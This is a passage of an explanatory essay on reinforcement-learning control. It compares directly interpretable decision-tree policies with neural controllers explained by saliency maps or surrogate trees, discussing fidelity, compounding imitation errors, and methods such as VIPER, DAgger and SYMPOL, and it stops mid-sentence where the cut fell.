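# Inherently Interpretable Policies and Explained Neural Agents in High-Stakes Control

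## The case for interpretable models, carried over to control

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to control something, such as a game character, a robot, a building's heating or an insulin pump. Training produces a policy, the rule for picking an action in each situation. A neural network now usually computes that rule, and nobody can read the rule off the network's weights. Engineers who want to know what the policy will do can either keep the network in charge and use a separate method to explain it afterwards, or run a policy that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree.

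Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since at least 2018 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. Most of her examples are predictions, such as whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release or whether a borrower will default. A controller, by contrast, acts repeatedly, and each action changes the conditions for the next. Each part of her argument therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to a controller such as an insulin pump.

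### States, actions and return

The standard model of a control problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the controller acts. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with Type 1 diabetes. The state is the patient's data, such as diet, exercise and weight. The action is a dose of insulin, and the reward is positive when blood sugar is in the healthy range and negative otherwise.

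A policy π maps each state to an action. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right], \qquad s_0 \sim T_0, \quad s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

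where R is the reward function, T the transition function and T₀ the distribution of starting states. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Notice that π occurs in two places. It picks the action that earns the reward at time t, and it also helps to determine which state comes at time t + 1.

The same paper has an example small enough to check by hand. Four cells form a square, with x and y coordinates of 0.5 or 1.5. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the goal is the bottom right cell. The agent earns a reward only for actions taken in the goal cell, and once it reaches that cell, it stays there.

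A decision-tree policy compares one state variable with a threshold at each internal node and holds an action at each leaf. This grid needs only one comparison. The agent goes right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. From the bottom left cell, it steps right into the goal. From the top left, it goes right to x = 1.5, then down into the goal. If each step in the goal earns 1 and γ is 0.99, the return from the top left is 0.99² × 100, or about 98. No policy can do better, because the goal is at least two moves away.

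There are eight optimal policies, though, because right and down are equally good in the top left cell, and all four actions are equally good in the goal. Exactly two of these policies fit into a tree with a single question (the other is "if y ≤ 1, go right; otherwise go down").

### Rudin's argument in four parts

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a paper that later work usually cites by its 2019 version, defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Her case against explaining such models and deploying them anyway rests on three premises and a conclusion about policy:

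1. Explanations of black boxes can misdescribe what the black box computes.
2. An interpretable model is its own explanation.
3. Choosing an interpretable model need not cost accuracy.
4. So whoever deploys a black box should have to show that nothing readable would do as well.

Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the user can't tell which 10% to distrust. Even an explanation that matches every output may not be faithful, because two models can reach the same predictions from different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on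 race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that imitates COMPAS well can use race even if COMPAS doesn't.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that profound pessimism about such explanations now prevails in medicine and beyond, though the paper itself sets out to resist Rudin's conclusion. Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong as a general statement. Her proof by elimination works against an explanation that is simpler than the model and covers all of its behaviour, but not against a modest claim about one decision. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes such claims for policies with discrete states. Given one action in one state, its search finds the connected region of neighbouring states in which the policy would act the same way, and the smallest changes to the state that would alter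 the action. The search is exact within this setting, so it gives the user a true statement about one neighbourhood, but it doesn't explain the rest of the policy.

The premise that interpretable models explain themselves seems almost true by definition, and an example from Rudin shows its practical value. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules for predicting arrest within two years of release. They predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules and COMPAS had similar error rates. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that a 1% rate of typing errors would put a mistake in more than half of the completed surveys. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know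 this, whereas anyone who reads the three rules can see what they leave out.

By Rudin's own account, COMPAS is a black box only because its formula is a trade secret, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the owner published it. A neural policy is opaque even to its owner. COMPAS is therefore good evidence that an elaborate secret score can be unnecessary, but weaker evidence about neural networks.

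Readability also comes in degrees. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) call a model simulatable if a person can work through it by hand. They point out that a very deep decision tree fails this test, while a network with a handful of hidden units may pass it. A tree also doesn't help if its inputs are meaningless. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them, which is different from producing trust, since reading a model may well lower one's opinion of it.

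The argument depends most on its premise about accuracy, which Rudin states more cautiously than her title suggests. She calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, particularly for structured data with meaningful variables. In her project on electrical grid failures in New York City, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. The large gains came from understanding the model, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. In the 2018 FICO credit-scoring challenge, which instructed entrants to build a black box and then explain it, she reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and explained black boxes.

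Rudin's technical reason why simple models should often match black boxes is what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about as well as the best one. A finite dataset usually can't single out one model, and if many different models fit it almost equally well, there is a good chance that a simple one is among them. Rudin still defends this view. INFORMS (2026) reports that in her keynote at the society's analytics conference she called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability often simply wrong, and she argued against black boxes again in an August interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026).

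Rudin and her colleagues concede in their 2021 survey that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy. This matters for trees, whose readability depends mostly on their size.

Rudin therefore proposes considering a mandate that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The burden of proof would fall on the seller of the black box, and selling one when an equally good transparent model exists could count as a form of false advertising. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She admits that applying the mandate too broadly could drive companies away from areas where machine learning might do some good. She also accepts that some applications may require a black box, though she had not encountered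 one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

None of those four fields, as she describes her work in them, involved a learned controller.

### What changes when the model acts

Classification can be written as a control problem in which actions don't affect which state comes next. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the construction. The states are the training examples and the actions are the class labels. A correct label earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. After each action, the next example is drawn uniformly at random from the N examples, regardless of the action. The policy with the highest return is then the most accurate classifier.

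This removes the second π from the formula for J(π). A classifier loses one point for a mistake, with no further effect, but a controller's mistake puts it in a different state, where it may make another mistake, and so on to the end of the episode. For example, an overdose of insulin at noon changes the blood sugar the controller must act on at one o'clock.

The last of the ten "grand challenges" in Rudin and colleagues' survey is interpretable reinforcement learning, which they describe as harder than the supervised case for several reasons. Rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, as when a self-driving car is rewarded only when it reaches its destination. States depend on earlier actions. The learner also has to collect its own experience by exploring, rather than being given a dataset, so its current policy influences what it can learn next.

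In their tenth challenge, they write that as far as they knew in 2021, there were "no general interpretable well-performing methods" for deep reinforcement learning that would make an agent's actions or intent transparent. Most of the progress, they add, had been in post-hoc approximations, which their other principles warn against. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of the survey, which discusses the familiar thought experiment of an accurate but opaque robotic surgeon. They answer that there is no reason to expect an interpretable one to be worse, since interpretable models can match black boxes on the hardest computer vision benchmarks. But those benchmarks are classification tasks and a robotic surgeon is a controller, so the tenth challenge is the more reliable guide here. Their rule for high stakes is that interpretable models should be used "if possible", and in control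 it may not be possible.

The survey raises the question of under what assumptions an interpretable policy exists that is as good as the black box, and calls for a simple test that a modeller could use before searching for one. Its example is a 2018 system that expressed policies as short programs in a readable language and did slightly worse than the networks it started from. The survey gives two possible reasons, that no short program does well on the task or that imitating a network was a bad way to look for one. The two problems call for different remedies. Restriction loss is the return lost because even the best tree or program of the allowed size falls short of the best policy. Search loss is the return lost because training doesn't find the best one of that size. A single disappointing result isn't enough to distinguish them. Kohler and colleagues offer a partial answer to the existence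 question for maze-like problems, citing a proof that optimal tree policies exist there.

The Rashomon argument also does not transfer as it stands. It starts from the uncertainty left by a finite dataset, but a controller that trains in a simulator can generate as much experience as its designers will pay for. Even with ample data, several policies may still perform equally well because some choices make no difference. This is why the grid world has eight optimal policies, two of which are one-question trees. Finding out how often this happens in real control problems requires checking them case by case.

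Self-explanation carries over better, although a tree doesn't show why its actions succeed. The survey reproduces a learned tree for Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. A plot of the policy over the pole's angle and velocity makes it easy to see that the policy treats left and right differently, which is useful to know before switching the controller on. But while a reader can tell from a rule such as "If x ≤ 1, go right" what the agent will do in every cell, they also need to know the map to see that it reaches the goal. The survey lists as an open question whether interpretable models could capture the longer-term consequences of actions.

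These difficulties weaken the mandate more than they weaken the reasons behind it. In the recidivism case, someone could show that an equally good interpretable model existed by producing three rules. For a controller, a company could try every available method, get a poor tree each time and truthfully report that it had found nothing as good as its network, even though an equally good interpretable policy might still exist. Rudin's weaker proposal is more workable, because a deployer can meet it by measuring the return of the best interpretable policy anyone has found and publishing that figure next to the network's.

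### A network with an explanation, a distilled tree, a directly trained tree

The literature usually divides methods into two groups, as *TREX* (2026) does. Intrinsic methods build agents that are interpretable by design, using structures such as decision trees, while post-hoc methods apply a separate technique to an opaque agent after training. A tree fitted to a trained network is hard to place in either group. Rudin and colleagues classify such trees as post-hoc approximations, but Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, count the same technique as one of the two main ways to obtain an interpretable policy. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how the tree is used afterwards. It is clearer to classify methods by what selects the actions and what people read to understand them.

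| Arrangement | What picks the actions | What people read | What can go wrong between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with post-hoc explanation | The network | A separate account of the network | Fidelity gap |
| Distilled tree | The tree, fitted to a network | The same tree | Nothing, but the tree may earn less than the network did |
| Directly trained tree | The tree, optimised for return | The same tree | Nothing |

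In the first arrangement, the explanation may be a heat map over the inputs, a list of influential variables, or a surrogate tree, which is fitted to the network while the network stays in control. Fidelity is the share of states in which the explanation gives the same action as the policy it explains. The fidelity gap is the difference between the behaviour the explanation describes and the deployed policy's behaviour. Rudin's warning about unfaithful explanations applies fully here.

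The same surrogate tree becomes a distilled tree when it replaces the network as the controller. Its disagreements with the network are then differences in behaviour rather than errors of explanation, and they may be serious or harmless. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) call the mismatch between the policy that training optimised and the tree that people interpret "information loss". The practical measure is the drop in return when the network is converted to a tree.

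Fidelity is a poor predictor of that drop, and the grid world shows why. Kohler and colleagues trained an expert policy on it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. The expert was reliably optimal over 100 runs. When the algorithm broke ties between equally good actions by always taking the one listed first, the most likely result was an expert that goes left in the goal cell, where it makes no difference. Such an expert uses three different actions, and a tree with one question has only two leaves. Suppose the expert goes right in both left-hand cells. Then two trees copy it equally well:

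| Cell | Expert | Tree: right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down | Tree: right if x ≤ 1, otherwise left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | right | right | right |
| Top left | right | right | right |
| Top right | down | down | left |
| Goal (bottom right) | left | down | left |

Each tree agrees with the expert in three of the four cells. The tree that ends in "down" is optimal. The tree that ends in "left" earns nothing if it starts in either of the two top cells, because it moves back and forth between them forever. A learner can tell the trees apart by measuring return, but not by counting agreements with the expert.

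This is a toy example, and the failure isn't inevitable. VIPER, a 2018 method that trains a tree to imitate an expert, almost always found an optimal one-question tree when Kohler and colleagues broke ties at random. But an arbitrary choice by the expert that did not worsen its own performance was enough to make imitation less reliable.

Distilled trees can also grow too large to interpret. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues note that trees often have to become deep to represent what a network does. Two years later, Ringer and Tokic (2026) likewise note in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that people can run and analyse the extracted trees, but that the trees often remain too large to understand reliably. A tree with thousands of nodes explains little, even though it has no fidelity gap.

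A directly trained tree is adjusted to raise its own return instead of imitating a neural policy. No return can therefore be lost in conversion, and the tree can't be affected by an expert's arbitrary habits. According to Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, this route has led to less complex policies than imitation, but training is unstable and there is little theory behind it. If such a tree earns less return than the best possible policy, the loss must come from restricting the policy to a tree or from failing to find the best tree.

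## How explanations of a neural controller can misdescribe it

Two common ways to explain a neural policy are saliency maps, which are heat maps over the network's input, and surrogate trees, but both can be wrong. Saliency maps mislead mostly because people read more into them than they measure. Surrogate trees can mislead because researchers usually score them one state at a time, although a controller's choices have effects over a whole episode.

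### What a saliency map measures

Most tests of saliency maps for controllers use Atari video games, in which the network receives the screen as pixels and picks a joystick move. To make a map by perturbation, a program spoils a small patch of one frame, feeds the spoiled frame to the network and records how much the output changes. It does the same for patches all over the screen and colours each patch by the size of the change. In a 2018 version designed for Atari agents, the program blurs a circle around a pixel λ and computes

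$$S(\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'(\lambda)) \rVert^2$$

where I is the original frame, I′(λ) is the frame with the blurred circle, and π(I) stands here for the list of scores that the network gives to all the actions. Other methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, or mask a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour.

Each value in the map therefore measures only how the output changes when that patch is blurred. It doesn't show what the network would do if the object in the patch moved. The game also never produces blurred patches, so the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its response to real frames.

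People nevertheless use the maps to support claims about what an agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test even in principle. For example, one paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it isn't clear what experiment could disprove that.

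### Changing the game to test the map

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. They used a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object and the displayed score, so they could change the game itself and have it draw a normal frame instead of corrupting pixels in the image. They trained their agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

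In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known trick is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top layers. Saliency maps often show high values around the tunnel, and a popular reading is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. High values in a single frame are poor evidence for this. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the high values should appear around a tunnel anywhere in the wall. But when researchers shifted the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel became weaker on the left and stronger on the right, and moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern. The experiment measured the saliency maps, not how the agent played, so it doesn't prove that the agent never aims at tunnels.

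In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place along a memorised route. The researchers reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change affected the reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, so the network did depend on the score in some way. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they gave almost no indication of which changes to it would get the agent killed.

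An enemy's distance from the player had little to do with its saliency, although watching the maps had also given the researchers the impression that closer enemies were more salient. In 1,000 recorded frames, the relationship between distance and saliency was weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

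Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but shouldn't count as explanations. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) asked a more basic question, whether the highlighted pixels drive the network's output at all. They compared five perturbation methods on four games. Their main test starts with a completely obscured frame and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output for the action it originally chose should recover quickly. They ran the same test with random maps as a baseline.

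None of the five methods did well on every version of this test. Results depended on whether the spoiled pixels were black or random noise, and on whether the test tracked the network's estimate of how well the game was going or its preference for the chosen action. When the test used random noise and tracked the preference for the chosen action, all five scored below the random maps on Frostbite and Space Invaders, although scores varied a lot between frames. Making the maps with a different kind of perturbation raised the best methods' scores above those of the random maps, but these new maps scored about the same as random ones when the spoiled pixels were black.

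Huber and colleagues also replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. Randomising the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the action, did little to change maps from the 2018 formula above, probably because the formula adds up changes in the scores of all actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change in the chosen action's score, the maps became much more sensitive to the learned weights.

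Two valid heat maps of the same frame can differ because they measure different things. SARFA, a method that isolates the chosen action, never highlighted the on-screen score in the examples that Huber and colleagues inspected, while the other methods regularly did. The score helps indicate how well the game is going but is little help in choosing which way to move. A viewer can't tell from a single heat map whether it reflects how well the game is going or which way to move.

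Saliency maps are more useful when researchers test predictions based on them. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency within each object on the screen, averaged it over a fixed set of frames and tracked the averages through training. In Breakout, agents trained with A2C and a related algorithm, PPO, ended up with about 20% of their saliency on the bricks. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two neural versions of Q-learning that reuse stored experience, ended up with about 60%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the reward of the DQN and QR-DQN agents collapsed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, as a control, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

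This weakness would have been easy to miss, because the QR-DQN agents scored about as well as the A2C and PPO agents. The high saliency on the bricks also appeared with three other saliency methods. In a second experiment, on a version of Pong with two balls, the agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency. But Beylier and colleagues state clearly that their profiles can't establish on their own whether a policy uses a feature. The map helped identify what to recolour, and the recolouring established whether the policy used it.

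### Surrogate trees and what fidelity leaves out

A surrogate tree covers more than a saliency map, since it gives an action for every state. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that fit a readable copy to an opaque policy, and half of them use decision trees. In the simplest recipe, a program runs the network, records the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fits a tree to these pairs as in any classification task. To check the result, researchers compute the fidelity:

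$$F(\hat\pi, \pi) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

Here π is the network's policy, π̂ is the tree, S is the set of test states, and the term in the sum is 1 if π and π̂ choose the same action and 0 otherwise.

The choice of S matters because common situations dominate the average if S contains the states the network usually visits. Suppose an insulin controller spends 1% of its time in states where the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low. A tree that mispredicts the controller's action in all of those states but is right everywhere else has a fidelity of 99%.

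Per-step fidelity also doesn't show how disagreements accumulate over an episode. If a tree agrees with the network on 98% of steps and disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all 200 steps of an episode is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, and they disagree four times on average. Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. A tree might fail only in one region of the state space, so that many episodes contain no disagreements and a few contain dozens.

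How much the tree's errors matter depends on how people use it. If an operator watches the network and consults the tree at each step, the tree is wrong about one time in 50, but the errors don't build up because the network still chooses the actions. If the operator instead runs the tree in a simulator to predict where the network will take the system after 200 steps, the first disagreement that matters puts the simulation in a different state from the one the network would have reached. Everything after that may describe an episode that the network would never produce. If the tree replaces the network as the controller, the same thing happens to the real system.

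### How errors compound, and what DAgger does about it

Imitation learning, the study of how to copy an expert's behaviour from examples, has a standard result on this problem. The expert can be a person or, as here, a trained network. Let the task last T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and write C(π) for the expected total cost of a policy. Let ε be the share of steps on which the copy disagrees with the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

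$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

One factor of T arises because the copy can make a mistake at every step, so the chance that it departs from the expert at some point in the episode is at most Tε. The other arises because one wrong action may put the copy in a state that the expert never visited. Its training data has no examples of what to do there, so it may incur the full cost on every remaining step. The bound is tight, so in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

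At 98% fidelity over 200 steps, T²ε is 800. The total cost can't exceed 200, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 2, the copy would need 99.995% fidelity.

That is the worst case, and many systems are more forgiving. Ross and colleagues let u stand for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is the disagreement rate on the states that the *copy* visits, the bound becomes

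$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi) + uT\varepsilon$$

When the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small. With u = 3 and the other numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 12. But some mistakes are permanent, and then u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

Plain imitation can't make use of this better bound, because it never collects data from the states that the copy visits. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does collect it:

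1. Record the expert's behaviour and train a first copy on it.
2. Let the copy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new copy on all the data so far, and go back to step 2. At the end, keep the copy that performed best in validation.

The third step can take a lot of work when the expert is a person. A neural policy can label as many states as needed, so DAgger is well suited to turning networks into trees. VIPER, the tree-imitation method from the grid-world example, builds on it.

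But DAgger can't make a small tree capable of copying a complicated network. The ε in its guarantee is the error of the best allowed policy on all the states collected during training. If every tree of the allowed size disagrees with the network on 10% of those states, more rounds of DAgger won't remove the disagreement. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, and decision trees aren't normally fitted with one.

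More recent theory is more favorable to plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which depends on how much probability the copy gives to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert that applies the same rule at every time step, they prove that the performance gap between the copy and the expert grows only linearly with the length of the episode, even without asking the expert for new labels. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't make the copies worse relative to the expert.

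This result usually doesn't apply to surrogate trees, because its main assumption is that the class of policies available to the learner contains the expert. That is plausible when one network copies another of the same design, but usually false when a tree with a dozen leaves copies a network. Foster and colleagues also confirm that the bound used to convert a disagreement rate into a loss of performance is tight in general, even in problems with three states. A fidelity figure alone therefore guarantees very little about performance over a long episode.

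Another way to limit compounding errors is to explain only the near future. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) builds a new tree for each situation. The program makes many simulated copies of the current state, runs them forward and groups them at each step by the action the network ranks highest. It adds branches until the tree approximates the network closely enough or reaches a size limit, at which point it merges the remaining cases into the nearest branch. Each node is a future action with an estimated probability, rather than a test on a variable. A security analyst, for example, could review the likely course of a response to a cyberattack before approving its first step.

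If the network runs freely, it can still leave the tree when something happens that the simulations didn't produce. Mern and colleagues therefore also describe a version that restricts the network to actions on the current branch. This guarantees that the controller stays on the tree, but the tree now explains the restricted controller rather than the original network. Changing the controller to fit its explanation is a step towards using an interpretable policy in the first place.

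### When fidelity and performance come apart

In the grid world, fidelity was a poor guide to return. The results in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) suggest that the same can happen in Atari games. SILVER makes readable copies using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the input variables. Qian and Zhao's version first compresses the Atari screen into 16 numbers. It computes Shapley values for many states, sorts them into as many clusters as there are actions, and picks out states on the borders between clusters. It then records the action the network would take in each border state and fits a simple model to those actions. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, this gives only 36 border states.

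One of these copies, a logistic regression fitted to a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, had a fidelity of 82.9% but played noticeably worse than the original. A decision tree fitted to a DQN agent in RoadRunner had a fidelity of only 54.7% but scored slightly higher than the original. The comparison is rough because the two cases differ in the game, the network and the type of copy, but choosing between these copies by fidelity would have meant picking the one that played worse than its original.

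The high-fidelity failure is not very surprising, because a copy with a fidelity of 82.9% has only about a 2% chance of getting through 20 steps without a disagreement, again assuming that steps are independent. The low-fidelity success is possible because many disagreements don't matter, and a few may be improvements.

The RoadRunner tree plays well and could replace its network without information loss, but as an explanation of that network it would be wrong almost half the time.

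Another problem with these trees, which Qian and Zhao acknowledge, is that the 16 numbers have no clear meaning. For example, the tree for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man first checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and a reader can follow that step without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

### Policies that behave alike and differ inside

A surrogate that matched its network in every state the network visits would still leave something unexplained. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, using a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of every outcome, to find an optimal policy, then trained 100 networks to imitate it. The networks had the same training data and differed only in their random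 starting point.

Gross and colleagues used the model checker to compare the networks' behaviour exactly, rather than from a sample of test runs. Of the 100 networks, 82 visited the same states, took the same actions there and completed the five jobs with certainty. They then used saliency to rank the ten input variables by importance for each of these 82. The rankings differed. For example, fuel ranked second for some networks, while the taxi's horizontal position ranked second for others.

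On its own, this would be weak evidence that the networks differ inside, given how unreliable saliency can be. The more convincing result came from changing the task. Gross and colleagues took five of the networks and asked them to complete more than five jobs. The table gives the probability that each network completes all of them:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
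| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

An optimal policy can complete ten jobs with certainty, but none of these five networks can complete nine. The number of finished jobs is one of the inputs, so the networks probably fail because the longer tasks produced input values that did not occur in training.

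No test on the five-job task could have distinguished the five networks. A surrogate tree that matched one of them perfectly on that task would have matched the other four too, so it couldn't have predicted which would fail at the sixth job. The saliency rankings might in principle have done better, but Gross and colleagues don't show this and leave the link between rankings and particular failures to future work.

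A tree that is itself the controller can also act badly in unfamiliar states, but a reader can check its behaviour in those states in advance by following its branches. For a taxi that has already finished five jobs, for example, the reader can see what the tree will do before a sixth job arrives.

### Intervening on the network itself

The strongest defence of neural controllers is that none of these explanations describe the network's internal mechanism, which researchers can also study directly. They can form a hypothesis about what one part of the network computes, then change that part to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Such an experiment provides the causal evidence that Atrey and colleagues found missing from most claims based on saliency maps.

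*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and the network learned a mixture of going to the cheese and going to the corner. The researchers identified eleven channels that track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a sheet of artificial neurons laid out like a map of the maze. The researchers could redirect the agent towards other places by editing the activity in these channels, without retraining the network. Their control was only partial, and they found that the network represents its goals redundantly.

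Sokoban is a harder test, because the player has to push boxes onto targets and a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a Sokoban network. For each square, the classifiers could predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these predictions amount to a plan. When the researchers wrote a different plan into the network's activity, the agent tended to follow it. In *Interpreting Learned Search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced how a network of the same kind builds its plans, and found connections that extend a path square by square, both forwards and backwards. They describe the network as partially reverse-engineered.

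These studies establish more than a saliency map or a surrogate tree can. The network computes and uses the Sokoban plan, so a researcher who reads it knows something about moves the agent hasn't made yet. Rudin's objection that explanations "must be wrong" doesn't apply to such a finding, just as it doesn't apply to a modest claim about one decision.

The findings are also of limited use to someone who has to approve a controller. If an edit to the plan changes the agent's route in most of the positions tested, then the plan matters in those positions. Such a result doesn't show how often the network acts for some other reason, or what it does when its plan is mistaken. To measure the unexplained share of behaviour, researchers would need to write down the algorithm they believe they have found, run it in place of the network, and calculate the share of states in which the two choose different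 actions. That share would be one minus the algorithm's fidelity as a surrogate, and measuring it would require the same care about rare states and long episodes as any other fidelity measurement. Nobody appears to have done this for the maze network or the Sokoban networks, so the unexplained share of their behaviour is unknown.

Both are also puzzle worlds in which the researchers already knew what a goal or a plan would look like, so they knew what to search for. This is less clear for a heating system or an insulin pump. The taxi networks diverged after only a change of random seed, so an engineer who retrains a controller can't assume that the earlier account of its internals still applies.

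## Training the tree directly and what happens to the fidelity gap

A tree that runs in place of the network has no fidelity gap, whether it is distilled or trained directly. The remaining problem is information loss, which affects only distilled trees.

### What counts as exact

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the paper that introduced VIPER, already treated a distilled tree as a policy in its own right. They used the network as a teacher and then checked properties of the tree itself. For such a tree, the information loss is

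$$J(\pi_{\text{net}}) - J(\pi_{\text{tree}})$$

which is negative if the tree happens to do better than its teacher.

Exactness alone is not very useful, since a network's weights also describe it exactly. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives a way to convert a neural controller into a tree that computes the same function, to study whether this makes the controller easier to verify. The conversion loses no return and leaves no fidelity gap, but a person may not be able to read the resulting tree. Rudin's argument requires a description that is both exact and small.

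There are several ways to train a small tree directly. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) finds tree policies by search. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues) introduces SYMPOL, which instead trains a tree with the same kind of algorithm that trains neural policies.

### How SYMPOL trains a hard tree

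Those algorithms rely on gradients. They calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the result, then move every parameter slightly in the direction that improves it. This doesn't work on an ordinary tree, because moving a threshold from 1.80 to 1.79 usually doesn't change any action.

SYMPOL starts by writing the tree as arithmetic. A full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, and its policy is

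$$\pi(s) = \sum_{l=0}^{2^d-1} a_l \, L_l(s)$$

where a_l is the action stored in leaf l, and L_l(s) is 1 if state s ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise. L_l(s) is a product with one factor for each question on the way to the leaf. A factor is 1 if the state's answer leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. Only one leaf has no zeros in its product, so the sum is simply that leaf's action.

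The answer to a question about variable i with threshold τ is

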